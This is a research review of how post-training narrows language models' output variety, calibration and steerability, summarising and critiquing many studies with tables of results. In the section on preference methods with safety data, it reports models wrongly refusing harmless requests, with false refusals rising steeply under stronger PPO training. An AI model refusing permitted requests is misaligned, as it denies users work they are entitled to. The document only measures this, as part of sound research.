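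Mohammadi also had each model complete the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's accounts of the computer scientist fell into four groups, and their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model. When Mohammadi changed "She was" to "She was not" partway through one of these accounts, the chat model produced a few improbable words and then returned to one of its usual versions. In a third test, the average entropy over the five most likely next tokens was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, out of a maximum of 2.32. None of these measures accounts for whether the text stays on topic, so some of the base model's extra variety may have been worthless.

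A stricter test would distinguish real differences between people from noise. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) builds one from an experiment in which people picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk", and later picked again. If everyone shares the same loose associations, one person's two choices differ as much as two strangers' choices do, but if people really differ, each person's own choices lie closer together. The score is the average gap between the distance separating two people's choices and the distance separating one person's two choices, divided by √2. People scored 15.82.

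The researchers gave 199 words to ten open models. They simulated 150 people per model by raising the temperature or adding text to the prompt, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job. In a second task, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a clustering method estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of each. For real people, that probability was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals.

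*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that no model matched human diversity on the colour task. On the similarity task, only a few models without preference training reached the human level. Preference-trained models scored about the same as their counterparts or lower, except for the Gemma pair when temperature was varied. Unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than descriptions of people did. This casts some doubt on the colour measure, because it uses the absolute size of each gap and so rises with random variation as well as with real differences between individuals.

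### Default answers and answers on request

All of these tests mainly measure what a model does when it hasn't been told which answer to give. A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore separate two kinds of loss. Default collapse means a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective even when the user explicitly asks for it.

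Their study is a controlled experiment, not a comparison of released models. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six value dimensions. A model counted as steerable on a question if it followed instructions to answer from each side in turn.

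Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined more slowly. It also declined under DPO and RLHF, and fell further when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. Both effects spread to topics absent from training. Steerability lasted longer when the models wrote answers in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the requested option could still argue for it.

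When the models failed to follow the instruction, they usually also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Few of the failures were outright refusals. Training the models only on recognition questions restored much of the lost steerability but left most of the default preference in place, so the loss of steerability is at least partly separable from the default preference.

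Dierking and colleagues used training data far more one-sided than a real developer's would be, and they do not present their models as typical of deployed ones. They show that optimisation can remove a model's ability to give an answer as well as its tendency to give it. Zhang and colleagues recovered lost output with list prompts, which suggests that released models have mostly lost the tendency rather than the ability.

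Released models do show a different kind of fragility. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that banning a single common word or punctuation mark made the answers of seven instruction-tuned models 14–48% less comprehensive, while base models showed no systematic loss. Banning a conversational opener such as "Certainly!" reduced comprehensiveness by 40% in the most fragile model. Generating the answer in two passes recovered 59–96% of the lost length, so the models could still produce the material but depended on a familiar form to do so in one pass.

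### Repeated answers as a measure of doubt

Lost variety also makes it harder to tell when a model is unsure. One measure of uncertainty, semantic entropy, is the entropy of repeated answers grouped by meaning. Ten answers that split into groups of five, three and two score 1.03, and ten that all agree score 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's ten answers to a question all fell into one group, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. This happened on 28.5% of questions for the post-trained Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base model. The post-trained model's answers formed an average of 3.58 groups per question, compared with 9.26 for the base model.

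The size of the effect depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method compares pairs of adjacent characters, so it detects similar wording more than similar meaning. A stricter method, which groups two answers only if each logically implies the other, produced a single group on just 6–9% of the same questions. On the full set of 790 questions, the single-group rate was 40% with the character method and 79% with an embedding method. Answer length also matters. Liu's main runs stopped each answer at 40 tokens, and in a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 reduced the single-group rate from 32% to 8%. The base model's rate stayed near zero at every length.

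Other post-trained models showed much less of this, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for the 8B version of Tulu 3. Tulu averaged 9.31 groups per question, almost the same as its base model's 9.46. Yet it did worst of all at hide-and-seek in West and Potts's games. It can phrase an answer to a factual question in many ways and still be highly predictable when it chooses a hiding place, so a single test cannot show that a training recipe preserves variety in general.

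Liu then tested whether uncertainty scores could identify wrong answers, measuring the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Where all ten answers fell into one group, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5, because it gives every such question the same score. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs only one answer, scored 0.603 on those questions. On questions with several groups, the two methods scored only 0.572 and 0.587. Semantic entropy therefore performed poorly on this test even when the answers varied, so the collapse into one group explains only part of its weakness. Semantic entropy may not be more informative for a base model that gives nine or ten differently worded answers to nearly every question, because the score is nearly always close to the maximum.

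### Calibration before and after post-training

Token probabilities are an alternative to repeated sampling, but post-training changes them too. The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which Kalai and Vempala reprint. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was much worse after post-training.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the options and from the number it stated when asked how likely its answer was to be right. Using the option probabilities, they found higher calibration error in the instruction-tuned version in all nine comparisons, with a rise from 1.2%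 to 22.3% in the worst case. Calibration error based on stated confidence was lower after instruction tuning in six of the nine.

Tuning raised stated confidence in every comparison, but whether this improved calibration depended on how far the base model's confidence was below its accuracy. On easy science questions, Llama's base version was right 82.2% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49.2%. The tuned version was equally accurate and stated 90.4%. On a broad academic test, the base version was right 64.1% of the time and stated 48.2%, while the tuned version was right 68.4% of the time and stated 91.8%, so tuning replaced underconfidence with a larger overconfidence. A tuned model that states high confidence on everything will look well calibrated on easy tests and badly calibrated on hard ones.

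Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for every answer. The explanations shared more wording after tuning in all nine comparisons. On one of the tests, this held even when both versions chose the same answer and the explanations were equally long. In these models, variety fell whether calibration improved or worsened. Qwen's explanations became more alike on the science questions while its stated confidence became more accurate, and Llama's became more alike on the academic test while both kinds of calibration got worse.

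### Whether the lost variety was worth having

Some of a base model's variety comes from mistakes, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) proposes counting diversity only among answers that meet a quality threshold. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, three of which work, while a tuned model writes ten working programs, six of which are distinct. The base model's output is more varied, but the tuned model produces twice as many distinct working programs.

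On open-ended tasks that a computer could score, preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, often had lower diversity on measures that ignore answer quality. But they generally had more diversity among good answers than base models or models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. For anyone who needs many usable answers, this is a strong reason not to treat the drop in overall diversity as a loss.

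The result depends on what counts as good. Programs pass or fail tests, but poems have no such test, and a threshold based on people's preferences would discard some of the most original work. The base model's poems won every originality contest but ranked in the lower half on preference. The measure also leaves out novelty, so a model could score well with a dozen standard solutions.

Plain measures may also underrate the variety of tuned models' output, because they compare whole answers with one another and ignore the variety within each one. A tuned model's longer answer can hold several ideas that a base model would have spread over separate attempts. In Mohammadi's study, coffee-machine reviews averaged 457 characters from the chat model and 109 from the base model, although much of the extra length was repeated praise.

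Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training does not cause one kind of uniformity, the recognisable style of AI prose. The study measured how often 17 models, four of them trained by Mahapatra for the study, used 24 features of style, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". It then compared the results with large collections of mostly human text. Both base and post-trained models used many of these features far more or far less than people do. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the differences were not statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that neither instruction tuning nor RLHF makes the problem worse.

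That conclusion is much stronger than the data support. Average overuse rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in three of the pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth. Changes this large can miss statistical significance when a few extreme features dominate the average. In the post-trained version of the small model OLMo-1B, headers alone account for more than four-fifths of the average. Only two of the pairs included RLHF, and overuse rose in one and fell in the other. The study also measures how far a model's style departs from human writing, not how much its answers differ from one another, so it could not have detected most of the losses described above. It does show that base models already overuse some of these features when asked for an essay on remote work or climate change, so post-training cannot have caused that part of the overuse.

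### Which part of post-training is responsible

Comparisons of released models can mislead when the training method is misidentified. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a widely read early forum post, described strangely repetitive behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, including a strong preference for 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. Its original title attributed this to RLHF. The post now carries a correction, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly and had not used RLHF.

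A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the preference for 97, and across several prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the others. The reply argues that a KL penalty should keep an RLHF model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. As the KL formula shows, a weak penalty does little to keep the model close.

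Readers objected that the RLHF model was plainly narrower in use. One had asked both models for Japanese-style verse and found that text-davinci-003 kept producing greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 could change topic and form. The same reader pointed out that single-token entropy can fail to show this, since a model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story at a wedding party. The reply's author agreed that the effect was hard to measure and had not meant to deny that it exists. The author also acknowledges in the reply that the GPT-4 calibration result is a case where RLHF did make a model's probabilities more concentrated. The part of the reply's argument that still holds is that RLHF is not the only kind of training that can cause a collapse.

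Knowing the training method would still not show which reward caused a difference. Mohammadi notes that Llama 2's developers combined separate scores for helpfulness and safety into one reward. The study's subtitle, "The Price of Debiasing Language Models", attributes the change to efforts to remove bias and toxicity, but the chat model could equally have generated cheerful customers because raters liked upbeat, helpful-sounding answers. West and Potts found that versions of Llama with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to be worse at tasks that require unpredictability. Those versions also differed in their example answers, preference data and methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correctness.

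Some pairs come closer to isolating the effect of one kind of training. In four of the five pairs that Murthy and colleagues compared, both models had instruction tuning but only one had preference training. But one pair consists of Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and Zephyr, which other developers built from the same base model with different example answers, so a difference between the two could come from those examples. Qwen3, which had the largest collapse in Liu's tests, has no public version with SFT alone, so outsiders cannot even separate the effects of its post-training stages.

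The two models are also hard to compare using the same prompt, because a released assistant is trained to respond in a conversation and a base model is trained to continue a text. To find out whether rewarding refusals narrows the range of harmless answers, a developer would have to train two copies of one model that differed only in that reward, and prompt both in the same way.

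## Studies that follow variety through each training stage

Testing a model after every stage of post-training can show where variety disappears. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports the first controlled comparison of two stages. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with SFT to summarise Reddit posts, trained the result further with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions. The RLHF model's summaries got higher ratings from GPT-4, but its summaries of the same post were much more alike, in wording and by embedding distance. Its summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. A measure based on whether summaries contradict one another showed no meaningful difference between the two versions. Early tests on general instructions also found no meaningful difference, though the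 researchers suspected their measures were unsuited to long answers.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, even though a stronger penalty should preserve variety according to the KL formula. They did not measure the base model's variety, so their results cannot show whether SFT had already removed more variety than RLHF did.

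### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, including the base model, on 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions on contested topics. Three versions come from the Think line, one after each stage of training. Three more come from the Instruct line, which goes through the same stages but answers without writing out its reasoning first. The Instruct line's SFT examples come from a wider range of sources than Think's, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. For the other six, called RL-Zero, Olmo's developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a mixture. They trained two of the six for longer.

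The table shows how average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from the final Think or Instruct model to about 1.8. Wording often became more varied, however. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

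SFT accounts for more of Instruct's loss of variety than DPO does, both on average and on nine of the 15 tasks. The paper describes Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct as collapsing at DPO, which is too simple for Instruct. DPO does account for more of the loss on some of the other tasks. On one set of news articles, for example, the distance between Instruct's summaries fell from 0.279 to 0.223 at SFT and then to 0.075 at DPO.

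Instruct's 38% loss at SFT is also misleading, because its SFT started from the Think model that had just been through SFT and had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks, so SFT does not always narrow a model's answers. The wider range of sources may not explain the increase, since further training on almost any different text might raise variety in a model that had become so narrow. Olmo's developers did not release a model trained on Instruct's examples directly from the base, which would settle the question.

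### Whether the reasoning format is responsible

Think writes out its reasoning before answering and Instruct does not, so the format could explain some of the difference in variety between them. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made Think answer directly, and they measured only the final answers in both conditions. They report that this did not restore variety on any of the tasks. They conclude that the loss is built into the model's weights and that changes at inference, when the model is in use, cannot fix it on their own.

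Their measurements support this for maths and for questions on contested topics, but not for summaries. When the final Think model wrote without its reasoning, the distance between its summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The summaries also got worse. On the first news set, the share that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the restored variety probably comes from bad summaries.

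This exception also weakens the comparison between the two lines. After SFT, Think without reasoning produced slightly more varied summaries than Instruct on two of the three summary tasks. On those tasks, Instruct's apparent advantage may come from answering directly rather than from its training examples. Even without this exception, the conclusion about inference is too broad. Skipping the reasoning is only one possible change, and the list prompts in *Verbalized Sampling* recovered a good deal of variety without retraining.

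### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models are the closest test of what a correctness reward does without SFT and DPO. Even without a KL penalty, the version rewarded for maths kept all of the base model's variety on stories (0.543, against 0.540 for the base model) and most of it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.154 against 0.172).

The RL-Zero models had also improved very little over the base model, and training that barely changes a model will naturally leave its variety intact. On GSM8K, the first four solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

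One of the two models trained for longer may only appear to be an exception. Its stories stayed as varied as before, and its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. But its success rate on MBPP, another set of programming problems, rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so it may mostly have learned to lay out its programs in the way HumanEval's tests require. The study therefore cannot show how much variety a model would keep if a correctness reward alone brought it to Think's level of accuracy.

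Karouzos and colleagues also rank the rewards by how much variety they preserve, with instruction following first (99%), then maths, then code (88%). The ranking is fragile because the averages combine large changes in opposite directions. In the model rewarded for following instructions, variety fell by almost half on one set of everyday requests and doubled on a test of predicting a program's output.

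### Variety lost with the errors

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to estimate how much of the lost variety came from errors, comparing the distance among all answers with the distance among correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the final Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074, so about 65% of the fall remained after excluding errors.

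The same calculation for the final Instruct model gives very different results across tasks.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
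| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's own summary figures roughly match these for IFEval (83%), the maths tasks (57–64%) and HumanEval (under 10%). Its figure for MBPP, 38%, does not fit its measurements for either line. Since 38 is 100 minus 62, the paper may have mistakenly reported the share due to errors.

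The low figure for HumanEval is the least reliable. A model's average for correct answers covers only the problems that it solved at least twice, and the base model solved few. The paper reports the base model's success rate as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Either way, the base model's correct programs come from a small and probably easy set of problems, where there may be few ways to write a solution. If so, the comparison understates how much variety was lost among correct programs.

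IFEval is more informative about ordinary writing because any answer that meets a constraint, such as a required format, counts as correct. Nearly all the variety lost on this task was among correct answers, so eliminating errors does not explain the loss.

### Majority voting and quality

Variety among attempts is useful in majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its 16 answers being nearly identical and so lacking independent information, but Think was also already 93% accurate and had little room to improve.

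Comparing models at equal accuracy gives better evidence. On algebra problems, the maths-trained RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. But voting only helps when correct answers outnumber any single wrong one. On TruthfulQA, it lowered accuracy for every model, including the base model.

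Even with voting, the base model scored 13 points lower on GSM8K than a single answer from Think. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, also preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. But those stories were less varied: a set of 16 contained fewer than three effectively distinct stories, compared with about seven for the base model. A reader who wants one story is probably better off with the post-trained model, unless the judge is biased toward the conventional stories that post-trained models write.

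### Stories that become easier to predict

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested both the writing and the judging. They took the models from every released training stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had each model write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured how well the other family's base model predicted each story, using the average surprise per token. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the base model gave it as the next token.

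| Family | Base model's stories | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 1.915 | −9.2% | −7.0% | −7.7% |
| Zephyr | 2.105 | −24.9% | −24.0% | no such stage |

Stories became easier to predict at SFT, and later training did not make them any more predictable. DPO did have an effect on a second measure, which compared how predictable the stories were to a family's final model and to its base model. SFT stories were more predictable to OLMo-2's final model than to its base model by 0.121 per token, and this gap grew to 0.567 for DPO stories. DPO therefore seems to have moved the writing towards a style that this family's trained models predict well. Zephyr's models ranked the same stories similarly, so part of this style is common to both families.

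Predictability is closer to novelty than to diversity, because it compares each story with what a model has learned to expect from existing text. It is an imperfect measure of originality, because incoherent writing is also hard to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr's final model without losing quality. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but in a blind reading of four pairs the two researchers preferred the ordinary story every time. One of the less predictable stories contradicted itself about whether a river was on a map. Asking the model for a story that it would write less than 10% of the time did not make the stories less predictable. Some of the unpredictability that SFT removed may therefore have been incoherence, much as some of the variety lost on maths problems came from wrong answers.

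The same models then judged pairs of stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, trained models favoured predictable writing about as much as base models did. The estimated increase was below one percentage point for every judge, though the data are compatible with an increase of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. This makes it less likely that a bias towards predictable prose explains GPT-4.1-mini's 97% preference for Olmo 3's stories, although GPT-4.1-mini was not one of the judges tested here.

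Asking which story was more creative gave much worse results. The base models chose a real story over a scrambled copy 95% and 88% of the time. Every trained judge chose the real story less than half the time, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy in 87% of pairs. Researchers who rely on a small trained model to score creativity could easily mistake nonsense for originality.

### Preference methods with safety data mixed in

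Neither Olmo 3's stages nor the story experiment separates the effect of harmlessness training from the effects of the other things post-training rewards. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, at least used a known amount of safety data. They started with LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions and trained copies of it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, all on the same mixture of about 9,700 examples of ordinary instructions and 10,800 concerning harmful requests. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, while ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and does not use a reference model.

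Safety improved greatly. On one set of harmful requests unlike those in training, the SFT model complied 91% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Training reduced this to 46% with ORPO, 34% with KTO and 2% with both DPO and PPO. In most tests, the models wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless requests. Janiak and colleagues had to limit how far PPO moved from the SFT model, because false refusals rose steeply when it moved further.

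Embedding distance among answers to the same prompt fell under every method except ORPO, which was also the least safe of the four. Making the other models safer may have reduced their variety. But ORPO also stayed closest to the SFT model in general, probably because its training includes an SFT term, and that alone could explain both its variety and its lower safety. The experiment did not include a version of each model trained without the safety examples, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

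The losses were also fairly small. When Janiak and colleagues averaged embedding distance with measures of wording and logical overlap, the methods looked similar. They conclude that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect on variety. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made every model's answers more varied, with no loss of factual accuracy and no general loss of safety. Because this included the SFT model, users can regain variety this way even if the trained models remain less varied than the SFT model at the same temperature.

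### Training data against training method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety depends on the training data and not only on the method. The two Olmo lines go through the same stages but lose variety at different points, so the choice of method does not by itself determine the effect. But the lines differ in starting point and answer format as well as data, and nobody varied the number of models supplying the examples. Both lines also come from one model family at one size.

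The fixed order of the stages also makes their effects hard to compare. DPO may have removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies models' values rather than their variety, addresses this problem by comparing five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. A similar experiment on variety would show how much each stage's effect depends on the stages before it.

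Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested the effect of data more directly. From one pool of correct solutions, they selected two equal-sized sets, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They trained a copy of Olmo 3 7B on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle absent from the SFT examples, the copy trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. When a single model had written the whole pool, varied solutions still raised scores on maths tests by 3.4 to 6.2 points, so Olmo's two teachers need not themselves have been the problem.

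The proposed explanation is that SFT on varied solutions leaves more problems that reinforcement learning can use. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. After SFT on varied solutions, 54.7% of 64 maths problems produced a mixture of successes and failures, compared with 46.9% after SFT on similar solutions. The difference is only five problems, so the explanation is less well supported than the result. The experiment also measured how many problems a model could solve, not how much its answers varied.

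Training on human writing does not always restore variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that SFT and DPO on teaching material written by people mostly brought limited gains in the variety of teaching approaches. The gains were larger for feedback on student essays, but there the SFT model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as human teachers did. It also picked up the habit of asking questions from its examples and overused it, with a question in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% of the human ones.

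The training method affects variety even when the data stay the same. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes the narrowing partly to SFT neglecting rare patterns in its examples and partly to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Its proposed method changes how much the model learns from each token. At one typical setting, it multiplies the usual update by about 0.03 if the model already gives the correct token a 90% probability, and by about 1.2 if the model gives it 10%. A second adjustment discourages overconfidence. Across several models, the method produced more varied answers than ordinary SFT on the same examples, while keeping quality high. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding a curiosity reward to RLHF raised diversity scores by 16.7% for one small Gemma model and 6.2% for a larger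 one, compared with ordinary RLHF.

The amount of training also affects variety. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares models at three points in SFT. Between the second and third, accuracy on a maths test rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, while average next-token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. Stopping at the second point would have avoided this drop in entropy and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

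These experiments show that the data, method and amount of training can each change how much variety a model keeps. For Olmo 3, the data seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost overall, since the Think and Instruct models ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore expect broader training examples to slow the decline, but they expect that keeping substantially more variety to the end would require a different training algorithm.

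## Experiments that reward correct answers

There is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers narrows sampling, so that a model keeps producing the same few solutions. The evidence is mixed on a second claim, that the reward adds no new solutions, so that the model can solve only problems that its base model could have solved with enough attempts. People often confuse the two claims, but neither implies the other. A model might lose nine of its ten ways of solving one puzzle and still learn to solve another for the first time. Researchers can test both claims by applying RLVR to a model and comparing the result with the version it started from.

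### How RLVR updates a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, typically 8 or 16, and an automatic check scores each one 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive results and lowers it in the rest.

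If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training therefore leaves out the problems at the edge of a model's ability, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups.

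Common correct answers already gain more from each update than rare ones with the same reward, and small groups add to that advantage. For example, a model might solve a geometry problem by algebra in 40% of its attempts, solve it by drawing an extra line in 5%, and fail in the rest. In a group of eight attempts, it uses algebra about three times on average, and in about two-thirds of such groups it never draws the line. Training on those groups makes algebra more likely relative to drawing the line, so algebra is even more common in the next group. Entropy falls as one method becomes dominant, and researchers call a steep fall entropy collapse.

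Next-token entropy can fail to show a loss of variety, as it did with the stories that always ended at a wedding party. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several RLVR models with their starting models on maths problems. One was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained with RLVR for unusually long. Its average next-token entropy was higher than its starting model's (0.52 against 0.44), but its final answers varied less, with about half the entropy over 32 attempts (0.66 against 1.30). Part of this loss of variety was an improvement, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

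### Solutions a model stops starting

Many different routes can lead to the same final answer, and most maths problems have too many valid routes to list. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this difficulty by using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) work. They used a solver program to list every solution to 150 puzzles, then trained Qwen2.5-3B with a correctness reward and measured what share of the solutions it found in 320 attempts per puzzle.

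| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

At first, training widened the range of solutions, largely because the base model rarely gave answers in a valid format. After step 50, the share of solutions found fell by two-thirds. The final model still found slightly more than the base model, so comparing only those two would not have shown the decline. In a second run, with GRPO and a different starting model, variety also fell as accuracy rose.

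The final model rarely started the lost solutions, but it could still finish them. Without a hint, it completed a solution from a neglected family in 1.8% of attempts. When Zhou and Li supplied only the opening number and operation, as in "Let me try: 4 *", the rate rose to 21.2%. The same hint had produced 11.3% at step 50, so training had improved the model's ability to complete solutions that it now rarely started. Blending some of the final model's later layers with their step-50 versions increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

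Models' solutions lose the most variety on the problems they trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and sorted its solutions by their pattern of reasoning. For about 45% of a sample of training problems, the solutions followed no more than two patterns, compared with 22% for unseen problems. Outsiders can use this difference to guess, imperfectly, which problems a developer used. A benchmark can also exaggerate the loss of variety if its problems were in the training set.

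### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence that RLVR adds no new solutions comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base and RLVR-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of maths problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with images, using starting models that already had some post-training.

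The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32B base model's pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) was about nine percentage points higher than the trained model's. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school math contest, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

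An invented example with 100 problems shows how the two curves can cross. The base model solves each of 60 easy problems in 40% of attempts and each of 40 hard ones in 2%. After training, the model solves each easy problem in 90% of attempts and each of 30 hard ones in 4%, but it never solves the other ten.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 55.2% |
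| 16 | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| 64 | 89.0% | 87.8% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The trained model does better on most of the hard problems, and its average success rate on them has risen from 2% to 3%. It falls behind over many attempts only because it has no chance of solving some of the problems, while a model with a 2% chance per attempt will almost certainly succeed if it tries enough times.

Yue and colleagues could not remove the crossing of the pass@k curves by changing the training recipe. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, much as a stronger penalty had reduced variety in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only part of the lost performance.

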